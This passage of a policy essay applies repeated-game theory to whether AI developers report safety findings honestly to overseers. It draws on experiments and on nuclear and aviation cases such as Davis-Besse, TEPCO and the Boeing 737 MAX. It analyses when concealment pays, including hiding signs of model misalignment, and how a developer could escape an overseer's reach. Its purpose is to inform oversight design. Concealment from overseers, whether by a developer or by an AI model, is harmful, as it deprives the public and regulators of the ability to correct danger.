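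Kreps and colleagues also considered players who might enjoy cooperating when the other side cooperates. In that version, cooperation is possible only if each side is unsure whether the other is such a player, and even then it is not guaranteed. So an overseer's doubt about the developer may not be enough to sustain cooperation if the developer is certain that the overseer will act opportunistically.

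### Something left to lose at the end

The reporting game has only one equilibrium when the two sides play it once, so nothing they did earlier can change what happens in the last period. If a game has several equilibria in the last period, the players can agree to finish with a good one after a clean record and a bad one otherwise. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, such a game can sustain almost the same range of outcomes if it is long enough as the folk theorem allows in an endless game. Smith (1995) later established exactly when such a result holds in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*.

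For example, suppose that after the last report, the developer and overseer each decide whether to join a shared research facility. Both benefit if both join, and neither benefits from joining alone, so joining together and staying out together are both equilibria. They can agree that they will join only if no concealment has been discovered. If the facility is worth W to the developer, it loses 0.5 × 0.9 × W on average by concealing a finding in the last reporting period. Honesty in that period is then possible if W is at least about 22. The developer has 10.8 to lose one period earlier and 11.5 the period before that, so the expected end no longer rules out honesty in earlier periods.

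But the overseer also loses the facility if it carries out the threat, so both sides would again be tempted to agree on a fresh start. The threat is more believable if the overseer can offer the developer's place to a rival.

### How people behave near the end

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared games with fixed endings to games with random ones. The 390 participants, undergraduates in Los Angeles, played versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In half of the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after each round determined whether the game continued. With a three-in-four chance of continuing, a game lasted four rounds on average. In the other sessions, participants knew in advance how many rounds they would play. The table shows how many cooperated once they had some practice.

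| | First round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Random ending, four rounds on average | 46% | 35% |
| Fixed ending after four rounds | 35% | 11% |

In single-round games, 9% to 10% of participants cooperated, about the same as in the last round of the fixed game. Participants seem to have anticipated the ending, because they cooperated less from the first round. But more than a third still cooperated in the first round, even though backward induction predicts that nobody will.

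Experience slowly brings behaviour closer to the theory. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five earlier experiments and reports a new one, in which participants played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. In the version most favourable to cooperation, with eight rounds and a fairly small gain from cheating, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%. But among pairs whose cooperation lasted past the first round, the round in which it most often broke down moved one round earlier for every ten games played.

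Embrey and colleagues explain this by the plans participants learned. Most came to cooperate up to a certain round and cheat from then on. The best reply to someone who plans to cheat in round seven is to cheat in round six, so the planned round gradually moved earlier. Newcomers also cheated early for no good reason, and cooperation in the first rounds rose as they stopped. That rise hid the unravelling at the end and helps explain why earlier experiments seemed to contradict each other.

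To see how more experience would affect cooperation, they simulated 1,000 games with players who learned as each participant had. In the most favourable version, first-round cooperation was still above 80%, though declining. In the other three, overall cooperation soon fell below 10%. Removing the most cooperative players had only a limited effect on how quickly cooperation unravelled, so committed types may matter less than the theory of Kreps and colleagues implies. But when Andreoni and Miller tested that theory directly in 1993, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, they found that it predicted behaviour well.

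A regulator and an AI developer will probably have only one final period together, so they may never learn to stop cooperating many periods in advance. Their inexperience offers little protection in the last few periods, when people in laboratory experiments cheat even without much practice. If models keep getting more capable, concealment could also do the most harm in those periods.

### When nobody knows the date

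An uncertain end lowers δ. When g = 10, v = 4 and q = 0.5, honesty pays only if δ is at least 0.83. For a developer that values next period's money at 97% of this period's, honesty therefore still pays with up to a 14% chance each period that the relationship ends.

Very little uncertainty may be enough to prevent unravelling. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a theoretical paper, proves that even a very small departure from shared, exact knowledge of the last round makes cooperation possible. But δ still has to reach the patience threshold. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an experiment in which participants played between 23 and 77 repeated games, cooperation fell to low levels with experience when δ was below the threshold.

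A foreseeable rise in the risk that the relationship will end can do as much damage as a known last period. If δ is 0.9 today, but both sides are sure that it will fall to 0.75 in five periods and stay there, honesty will fail from that point on. Trust then unravels back to the present, even though neither side knows when the relationship will end. The same happens when the gain from concealment is expected to outgrow the value of the relationship.

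### Firms short of money

A company close to bankruptcy has a short expected future, and limited liability means that its owners don't pay for harm beyond what the company owns. It may also lack the cash for precautions it wants to take. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical variation in the sample, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the average accident rate for the 1980s, this would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

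The association was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, which makes it unlikely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. It was clearest among the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect. However, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Airlines close to their financial targets had more accidents, perhaps because a small saving could be enough to meet them.

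Workplace injuries also rise when money is short. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces with their parent companies' accounts for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average. They also examined three events that changed cash flow at some companies but not others: a tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries tended to fall at companies that gained cash and rise at those that lost it, especially if they had a lot of debt. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) adds that safety got worse when companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders gained more control over them.

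An overseer that relied on inspection records might miss such changes. Cohn and Wardlaw mention a smaller study from 2003 in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. They suggest that companies short of money may cut spending in ways that injure workers without breaking any rule inspectors check.

These studies measure safety rather than honesty. A company may also cut precautions because it has no cash, even if it expects to survive. Rose could not separate the effects of limited liability, shortage of funds and concern for reputation. Still, the results give an overseer a reason to check a developer more closely when its finances deteriorate, even if its record is good.

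### A prize larger than the relationship

A developer with plenty of money may also stop caring about the overseer's trust if it expects to win something much more valuable. For example, it might believe that the first company to build AI capable of replacing its researchers will improve its models so quickly that no rival can catch up. Such a lead might also remove the developer's need for the overseer's approval.

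Suppose that concealing a finding keeps a release on schedule and so gives the developer a chance w of a decisive lead worth P, after which the overseer's trust is worth nothing to it. With the usual numbers, concealment pays if

10 + wP > 18(1 − w)

A 7% chance of the lead is enough if P is 100, and less than 1% is enough if P is 1,000. Greater patience may not restore honesty, because a patient developer also values a lasting lead more.

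Fear of losing such a race has a similar effect. A developer that expects a rival to take the whole market also expects to lose the future value of the overseer's trust. Some developers' safety commitments let them relax safeguards if rivals do, so these companies have evidently considered that they might fall behind.

### Beyond the overseer's reach

Sometimes the relationship continues but the overseer loses its power over the developer. The developer might move its work to another country, or keep its strongest models for internal use when the overseer's powers cover only public releases. It might also become so important to the government that officials are afraid to punish it. In these cases, the overseer may still find out that the developer concealed something, but can do little about it.

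When a relationship ends on a known date, a large enough fine can still deter concealment in the last period, provided the courts can collect it. Fines don't deter a developer that expects the overseer to lose power, because it expects to be out of reach by the time the fine is due.

Reports may also become less complete where an overseer cannot see what happens. Rose estimated that from 1981 to 1986, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received only 1% to 5% as many incident reports for international flights as for comparable domestic ones. But airlines could hardly conceal accidents, and her data showed a 35% higher accident risk on international flights. She thought under-reporting probably explained at least part of the gap in incident reports, since the FAA knew less about events abroad and could not easily detect missing reports, but she could not rule out a real difference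 in the number of incidents.

An overseer that can predict when a developer will escape its control faces the same problem as when the last period is known. It therefore has reason to extend its powers before then, while it still has something to offer the developer or withhold from it.

### Expectations of a decisive lead

A developer acts on what it expects to happen, whether or not it is right. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive within five years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that some AI company researchers expected AI to automate AI research even sooner than the update's forecasters did.

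Those forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes estimates of when AI will reach various levels of ability. Their forecasts changed only slightly in August 2026 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), but much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Earlier, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic.

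They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028, then a little over a year away. To see how such expectations might affect honest reporting, suppose a developer thinks such AI would make the overseer's trust worthless. Each period is one quarter, and the developer values next quarter's money at 98% of this quarter's. If the risk is spread evenly until 2028 and continues at the same rate afterward, the developer's incentives with v = 4 and q = 0.5 are as follows.

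| Chance that trust becomes worthless within a year | δ per quarter | Expected loss from concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 42 |
| 35% | 0.88 | 14.7 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 9.4 |
| 65% | 0.75 | 6.1 |

If the developer gains 10 from concealment, honesty is its better option as long as the chance of the relationship ending is below about 48%. The developer would therefore report honestly at the low end of the forecasters' range and conceal at the high end.

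The forecasts come from people outside the developers, who also argue for pausing or slowing AI development, and a company's managers may not share them. They are evidence of what some well-informed people expected in November 2026, but they may be wrong. Even if they are right, such AI would not necessarily make an overseer's trust worthless. Governments might respond by requiring approval for every important use of AI, which would raise v.

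Expecting very powerful AI could also reduce what a developer gains from concealing certain findings. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align AI that can replace their researchers, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals the companies intend. A developer that agreed would have reason to fear that concealing a sign of misalignment could lead to its own destruction. It would therefore have reason to fix the problem, and to tell an overseer if it needed help or wanted rivals to slow down too. This fear would have less effect on how it handles findings that threaten only other people.

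### What outlasts the relationship

In a 1990 essay on corporate culture, David Kreps argued that a firm's reputation is an asset its owners can sell. An owner who plans to leave next year still has a reason to protect it, because a buyer will pay less for a firm with a damaged reputation. With v = 4 and δ = 0.9, the overseer's trust adds 36 in today's terms to next year's sale price. If half of concealments are discovered before the sale, the owner expects to lose 18 by concealing, as much as an owner who planned to stay for ever. But if only a fifth are discovered in time, the owner expects to lose 7.2, less than the 10 gained by concealing, and the buyer bears the remaining risk of discovery.

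Share prices can have the same effect on managers who own shares. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher. Other differences between companies could explain this, but the size of the effect is consistent with what employers pay workers to accept risk. But investors can account for a hidden danger only if they suspect it exists. Requiring departing managers to keep their shares for several years would give concealed findings more time to surface before the managers could sell.

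In 1986 the economist Jacques Crémer showed how an organisation can sustain cooperation even though every member eventually retires. The oldest members shirk because they have no future there, and their colleagues tolerate it. Younger members keep working because they would otherwise lose the benefits of cooperation later in their careers. Since people retire at different times, the organisation never reaches a last period. AI that replaced a company's researchers would undermine this arrangement, because many careers would end at once.

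An overseer can also make a developer post a bond, a sum of money that the developer forfeits if a concealment is discovered. If half of concealments are discovered and the bond earns interest for the developer until then, a bond of 20 deters a concealment worth 10, even in the last period. Since 1977, American coal mining companies have had to post bonds for restoring the land, and regulators release the money in stages as the work proceeds.

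When the bond is released matters as much as its size. Suppose each concealment still hidden has a 10% chance of surfacing in any period. If the developer gets its bond back after two periods, only 19% of concealments will have surfaced, and the bond has to be about 53. If the developer waits seven periods, 52% will have surfaced, and a bond of about 19 is enough. A neutral trustee should hold the money so that the overseer gains nothing from a false accusation. Large bonds tie up capital that small developers may not have.

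Legal liability can outlast the relationship without tying up money in advance, but a bankrupt company may not be able to pay. Insurance covers some of what such a company can't pay, although an insured developer may take less care unless the insurer checks its conduct.

A decisive lead would make all of these measures more expensive. If concealment gave a developer a 5% chance of a prize worth 1,000, that chance would be worth 50, the developer's total expected gain would be 60, and the bond would have to be 120. A developer that expected the lead to put it beyond the reach of the courts would fear losing only money that someone else already held.

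### When officials expect to leave

Officials can also expect the relationship to end, because they eventually leave their jobs. In the example based on Levin's model, the relationship was worth 3 per period to the overseer, which could gain 10 by making an example of a developer that had disclosed a problem. If an official cares only about the time left in the job, and the discount factor δ is 0.9, keeping the promise of fair treatment is worthwhile only while at least five more periods remain. A developer that knows the official will leave sooner has less reason to disclose anything, even if it expects to stay in business for decades.

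An election can have the same effect on a whole government. Ministers who expect to lose office may prefer a popular punishment now to good relations with developers that would help their successors. A new government may also refuse to honour the old one's unwritten promises, so developers may wait until after the election to disclose bad news. A government that expected to take control of the most powerful models would have little reason to protect its reputation with the companies that built them.

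Fixed terms that end at different times reduce the problem for agencies run by several people, as in Crémer's organisations. If five commissioners serve five-year terms and one leaves each year, most of them always have at least two years left. An agency can also put its promises in writing, as it would when rotating staff. But if the agency's legal mandate is due to expire, neither measure helps unless legislators renew the mandate well in advance.

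## What do nuclear power and aviation show?

Nuclear operators and aircraft makers deal with the same overseers for decades, usually with no known end date. Some of these relationships have produced frank reporting for more than 40 years, while others have ended in deception and deaths. The terms of the honesty condition help explain the difference: detection, punishment, the gain from concealment, the value of trust, and the horizon (how long both sides expect the relationship to last).

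### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A valve had stuck open in much the same way 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but nobody had told the operators at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to GAO, Congress's investigative office. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of the year.

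About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. The team rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5, the scale that American bank supervisors use, and INPO keeps the ratings confidential. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described a yearly closed meeting where INPO's president announced every plant's rating to the chief executives. An executive with a poor rating had to sit among people who knew that an accident at his plant could close their own plants.

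Rees's title refers to this shared danger. Klein and Leffler argued that a firm has less reason to be honest when its whole industry shares the blame. But shared blame also gives the other firms a reason to inspect it. Suppose carelessness at one plant adds one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an accident, and an accident would cost each of 50 other companies $500 million. Each company's expected loss is only $500,000 a year, but their combined expected loss is $25 million, which would pay for a great deal of inspection.

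Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to critical but private reviews and top executives' involvement, rather than to federal authority or costly penalties. The chairman of one utility said he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but knew less about its coal plants.

In Rees's account, federal authority played a larger role. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner that its corporate culture had to change. The company's president resigned and its chief executive retired early. Embarrassment in front of other executives had not been enough to change Peach Bottom while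 the plant could still operate.

The utilities also have a financial reason to care about INPO's ratings. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. A poor rating therefore costs a company money every year, even if the public never hears of it.

Operators might be less candid with INPO if outsiders could read everything it wrote. INPO gives the NRC its reports on condition that the agency keeps them confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld this arrangement against a public interest group that wanted to see them. The court reasoned that companies would stop volunteering information if the government released it. But confidentiality prevents the public from judging whether INPO is strict. The companies INPO inspects control it by design, because they are its members and elect its board. When INPO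 described its structure in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities.

INPO's results look good. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every American nuclear utility is a member and that the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO began. He also cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience, so INPO can't account for all of the improvement.

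Members also have a commercial reason to listen to INPO, whose executive vice president told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Companies that have never run a reactor haven't seen the benefit of avoiding shutdowns. Of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to another said it was too early to commit. Meanwhile the NRC was planning fewer inspections, partly because it trusted the industry's safety culture. An accident at a start-up could still hurt the older companies, but INPO has little it can threaten non-members with.

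### The reactor lid at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse's owner belonged to INPO too. In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of Davis-Besse and similar reactors about cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor's steel lid. Its staff wanted inspections by the end of the year and drafted an order to shut the plant. The company replied that its past inspections showed the plant could run safely until spring, and the NRC agreed to let it run until mid-February.

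Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the six-inch (15-centimetre) lid. A steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. Investigators concluded that the hole had been growing for at least four years and that managers had ignored the evidence because they were focused on profits, according to NBC News' *Nuclear plant owner fined $28 million*.

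The company probably didn't know about the hole when it wrote to the NRC, but it made false statements about how thoroughly it had inspected for damage. According to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. A fine for hiding known damage would not have applied to managers who had avoided finding any, but the NRC had asked how thorough the inspections were, so lying about them was itself an offence.

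An inspection due within months was almost certain to reveal the hole, and misleading the NRC gained the company only about seven more weeks of operation. Misleading the NRC is hard to explain as a calculated risk if managers knew how bad the damage was. It makes more sense if they expected to find minor cracks, repair them, and never have to answer for what they had written.

The NRC had also made the neglect less likely to be discovered. In 2004 Congress's investigators found that the agency had inspected less and asked fewer questions because it considered the company a good performer. The company's good record therefore helped it hide the neglect. INPO's inspectors, who were supposed to be more intrusive than the government's, did not prevent the damage either.

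The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2002 that concern for the company's finances had strongly influenced the decision to let the plant keep running. The agency's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, the NRC was behaving like an overseer that is unwilling to carry out its own threat because of the harm that would result.

Once the hole was public, the NRC kept the plant shut for two years and fined the company $5.45 million, the largest fine the NRC had ever imposed. The company paid another $28 million to settle the criminal case, and could not pass either sum on to its customers, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The company also spent roughly $600 million on repairs and replacement electricity, about 18 times as much as the two penalties together. The NRC's power to keep the plant shut was a far larger threat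 than the fines.

The penalties for individuals were light. One former manager received four months of home confinement and three years' probation, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). The NRC also sought to ban an engineer from the industry for five years. A ban may be the more serious threat to someone with a long career ahead.

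### TEPCO's inspection records

On July 3, 2000, an inspector employed by a General Electric subsidiary wrote to the Japanese government, giving his name and address. He reported that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified records about cracks in a reactor at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. The next day, officials asked TEPCO whether the report was true, and TEPCO said it couldn't confirm it. In December, the officials sent TEPCO documents that included the inspector's signature, according to The Japan Times (2002).

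The public learned of the affair more than two years after the letter. By then General Electric had told the regulator about many more suspect records, and on August 29, 2002, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) announced 29 cases. TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* shows that much of the investigation consisted of letters in which officials asked the company to check on itself.

According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear organisation, NISA said afterwards that it had needed time to protect the informant and had not known whether it had the right to investigate. The first explanation is hard to accept because NISA had given TEPCO the informant's name. Modern Power Systems gives another reason for the delay. Some sources said that the regulator could not confirm the first allegations because TEPCO had destroyed the records and repaired the equipment. This would fit Achim and Knoepfle's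 result that occasional inspections work only if breaches last long enough for someone to find them.

Exposing informants also makes later concealment harder to detect. In the earlier example, a secret shared by 20 employees had a 64% chance of coming out. If leaking one informant's name halves each employee's chance of reporting, the chance that the secret comes out falls to 40%.

Japanese rules gave TEPCO's engineers a reason to hide even harmless cracks. Japan had no standard for when a reactor could safely run with a small crack, so reporting one could mean a long and expensive shutdown for a defect that engineers elsewhere would have monitored. NISA's first review found no problem in 14 of the 29 cases and attributed them to technical disagreements between TEPCO and General Electric. It found that TEPCO might have failed to meet technical requirements in six. Japan introduced a standard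 for cracks in 2003. Some critics saw this as a reward for TEPCO's lies, but it also removed much of the incentive to hide cracks.

The chance of discovering false data had been very low. The regulator inspected plants every 13 months and made no surprise visits. In 2007 TEPCO admitted falsifying data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002, and Dawn reported that it would probably escape punishment because the three-year time limit had passed. The government had raised the maximum fine for a false report to $1.2 million after the 2002 scandal, but The Washington Times (2011) reported that no utility had ever paid it.

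TEPCO suffered heavily when the scandal broke, though largely through other channels. Its chairman and president resigned, along with three other senior figures. It had to stop all 17 of its reactors for inspection by April 2003, and needed consent from local governments as well as the regulator to restart them. Hanaoka writes in *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation* that the electricity supply in TEPCO's region had become critical by that summer. A regulator can't keep a company's reactors shut for long when it depends on that company to supply Tokyo's electricity.

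In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in 2012 that TEPCO, the plant's operator, and its regulators had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cause a total loss of power. It also found that an earlier safety body had asked the operators to write the justification for not planning for a long power failure. The commission concluded that the companies had captured their regulator, NISA. NISA had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so officials who were strict with TEPCO were also hindering their own ministry's policy.

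The chairman's English preface attributed the disaster to Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. Ikeda's *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident "Made in Japan"?* (2012) reports that the equivalent passage in the Japanese version describes regulatory capture instead. Ikeda accepts that capture explains the neglect of the tsunami risk, but objects to the commission's claim that utilities had steered research on radiation. He also argues that industry lobbying is more intense in the United States. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares four inquiries into the disaster and finds that they generally agreed that oversight was weak and preparation poor, with a partial exception for TEPCO's own report.

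Although the falsified records did not cause the tsunami disaster, they gave the government nine years' warning that it was relying on a company that concealed bad news. The government's main response was a fine that nobody had to pay.

### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn pilots at other airlines.

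In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and controllers to report such incidents, and promised not to punish most of those who did. But the FAA could fine pilots or suspend their licences, and many pilots didn't trust its promise, because an official under pressure after a near-collision might well want to know the pilot's name. The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports. NASA knew about aviation and had no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

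NASA's analysts read each report and sometimes telephone the person who sent it. They then return the identifying part of the form to the sender and remove identifying details from their records. The FAA sees only what remains, so it never learns who made the report and could not break its promise.

The FAA may still hear of a violation from someone else, such as a controller. The pilot can then produce the returned slip as proof of having reported it. The FAA can record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspension, provided that

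- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within ten days

Reports of accidents and crimes get no anonymity, and NASA passes them to the authorities.

This gives the pilot a reason to report a mistake. Suppose the pilot would lose 30 units from a suspension, and the FAA has a 10% chance of hearing about the mistake anyway. A pilot who stays silent expects to lose 3, while one who confesses to the FAA without protection would lose 30, so silence is much better. Reporting to NASA removes the expected loss of 3, so the pilot gains by reporting. The FAA gives up some punishment for honest mistakes, but a pilot who breaks the rules deliberately still risks the full penalty.

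NASA received about 400 reports a month at first. It now receives roughly 100,000 a year and has received more than two million in all. These numbers can't show how dangerous flying is, because people choose what to report and many report mainly to protect themselves. If reports of runway mistakes double, there may have been more mistakes or just more publicity about them. American airlines became much safer after 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and nobody has isolated the effect of the reporting system. The system's clearest achievement is getting people to describe mistakes that the regulator would otherwise rarely have heard about.

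This reporting system does little about companies with something to hide. The waiver protects individuals from penalties for their own errors, and pilots can report only what they have noticed. An aircraft maker that conceals a design flaw from the FAA deals with a different part of the agency and has very different incentives.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a fuel-efficient new aircraft from Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without training in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training. On an order of 200 aircraft, the discount would be $200 million, so Boeing had a financial reason not to disclose information that might lead the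 FAA to require simulator training.

The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees. The FAA describes Boeing's unit for such work as an independent group that represents the agency within the company. But Boeing paid these employees and controlled their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development and allowed it to operate at lower speeds. Two of its pilots misled an FAA group about this change, and the group, which decided on training, removed MCAS from its report. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. Boeing knew that such a slow response could be catastrophic, but the Boeing employees who represented the FAA did not pass this on to the agency. Boeing also waited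 more than a year to tell the FAA that a warning meant to show when two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the aircraft.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

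In September 2020, the Democratic staff of the U.S. House transportation committee released a report concluding the committee's investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the report's main themes, including production pressure, a "culture of concealment" and conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. Levin's *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020) notes that the report also blamed significant errors in government oversight. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

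The criminal case went on for more than five years. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two employees had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines, and $243.6 million was a criminal fine. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the agreement. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

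In January 2024, two days before the three years were up, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* reports that Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, that a judge rejected the terms in December 2024, and that prosecutors agreed in May 2025 not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant.

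The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse. He also wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Relatives of the dead appealed and lost in March 2026, when the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the law on victims' rights did not let it review whether the dismissal served the public. In April, the families asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

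The $243.6 million fine is only a little more than the $200 million in the Southwest example. It would deter a concealment worth $200 million only if the chance of paying it were at least 82%. Boeing lost far more from the aircraft's grounding, which lasted 20 months in the United States.

The FAA took longer to restore its trust in Boeing than prosecutors took to settle. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery, and began issuing these certificates itself. It returned part of this authority in September 2025 and more in July 2026, after months of review. According to the FAA (2026), the agency did or directly reviewed significant safety-critical work itself before certifying the smallest MAX in August 2026. It certified the largest in October. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that this approval triggered new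 safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet.

Withdrawing delegation is a credible punishment because the overseer benefits from it. While the FAA did the inspections itself, it learned more about each aircraft, and Boeing could still sell those that passed. But the inspections took up inspectors' time. One reason the FAA gave for returning the authority to Boeing was that inspectors could then spend more time watching production, where they could find problems earlier.

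### Comparing the cases

| | Gain from concealment | Detection | Value of trust | Punishment | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **INPO members** | Modest, since ratings stay private | Inspections by peers | Lower premiums, standing among peers | Peers and insurer, with the NRC behind them | Decades |
| **Davis-Besse** | Seven weeks of operation | Scheduled inspection | Fewer questions and inspections | Two-year shutdown, $33 million | Decades |
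| **TEPCO** | No repairs or shutdown for cracks | One insider, years later | Small, since oversight was light anyway | None for two years, then shutdowns | Decades |
| **Pilots and NASA** | Negative if the waiver applies | Pilots' own reports | Protection from penalties | Full penalty for deliberate violations | A career |
| **Boeing** | No simulator training | Two crashes | Delegated certification | Grounding, lost delegation, settlements | Decades |

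The successes and failures differ little in how long the companies expected to deal with their regulators. TEPCO and Boeing both expected the relationship to last as long as they did, and misled their regulators anyway. A long relationship makes honesty possible, as the folk theorem implies, but it also made both companies hard to replace and so hard to punish.

The gain from concealment differs much more. INPO and NASA both withhold what they are told from someone who might use it to punish the reporter, so the reporter risks little by answering frankly. In the failures, an honest answer could bring an immediate and expensive consequence: a shutdown at Davis-Besse and at TEPCO, and simulator training for Boeing's customers. An overseer can't always remove such consequences, because some protect the public, but it can avoid adding others. Japan added them by having no standard for harmless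 cracks.

The cases also differ in how likely detection was, but deterrence depends on how likely the person hiding something thinks it is. Boeing's pilots and TEPCO's engineers probably believed that the equipment was safe. Someone who expects no accident also expects no investigation, so even the threat of severe punishment after an accident does little to deter them. This is a serious weakness in relying on discovery after the fact, because the people most likely to conceal a danger may be those who don't believe in it. A random inspection can deter them because it doesn't depend on anything going wrong.

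Both successful arrangements also depend on a regulator with enforcement power. INPO needed the NRC to shut down Peach Bottom, and pilots value the slip NASA gives them because the FAA could otherwise suspend them.

### Choosing cases for their fame

People study Boeing and TEPCO because their concealment ended in scandal, and that selection makes the cause hard to identify. Suppose 100 companies certify some of their own work and three end in scandal. Anyone who looks only at those three will find delegated certification every time, even if companies without it do equally badly. The FAA has delegated certification work for decades, during which flying became much safer, so delegation alone can't explain what went wrong with the MAX.

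Lists of famous failures also leave out successful concealment. Brookings reports that the NRC's inspector general found 24 cases in which American nuclear plants had failed to report defective equipment, and few people outside the industry have heard of them. INPO's long success may therefore include lapses that never led to an accident.

Generalizing from famous successes such as INPO needs the same caution. The chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Like INPO, it asked companies to protect a shared reputation, but for many years it had no outside inspections and did not expel members that broke its code. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members.

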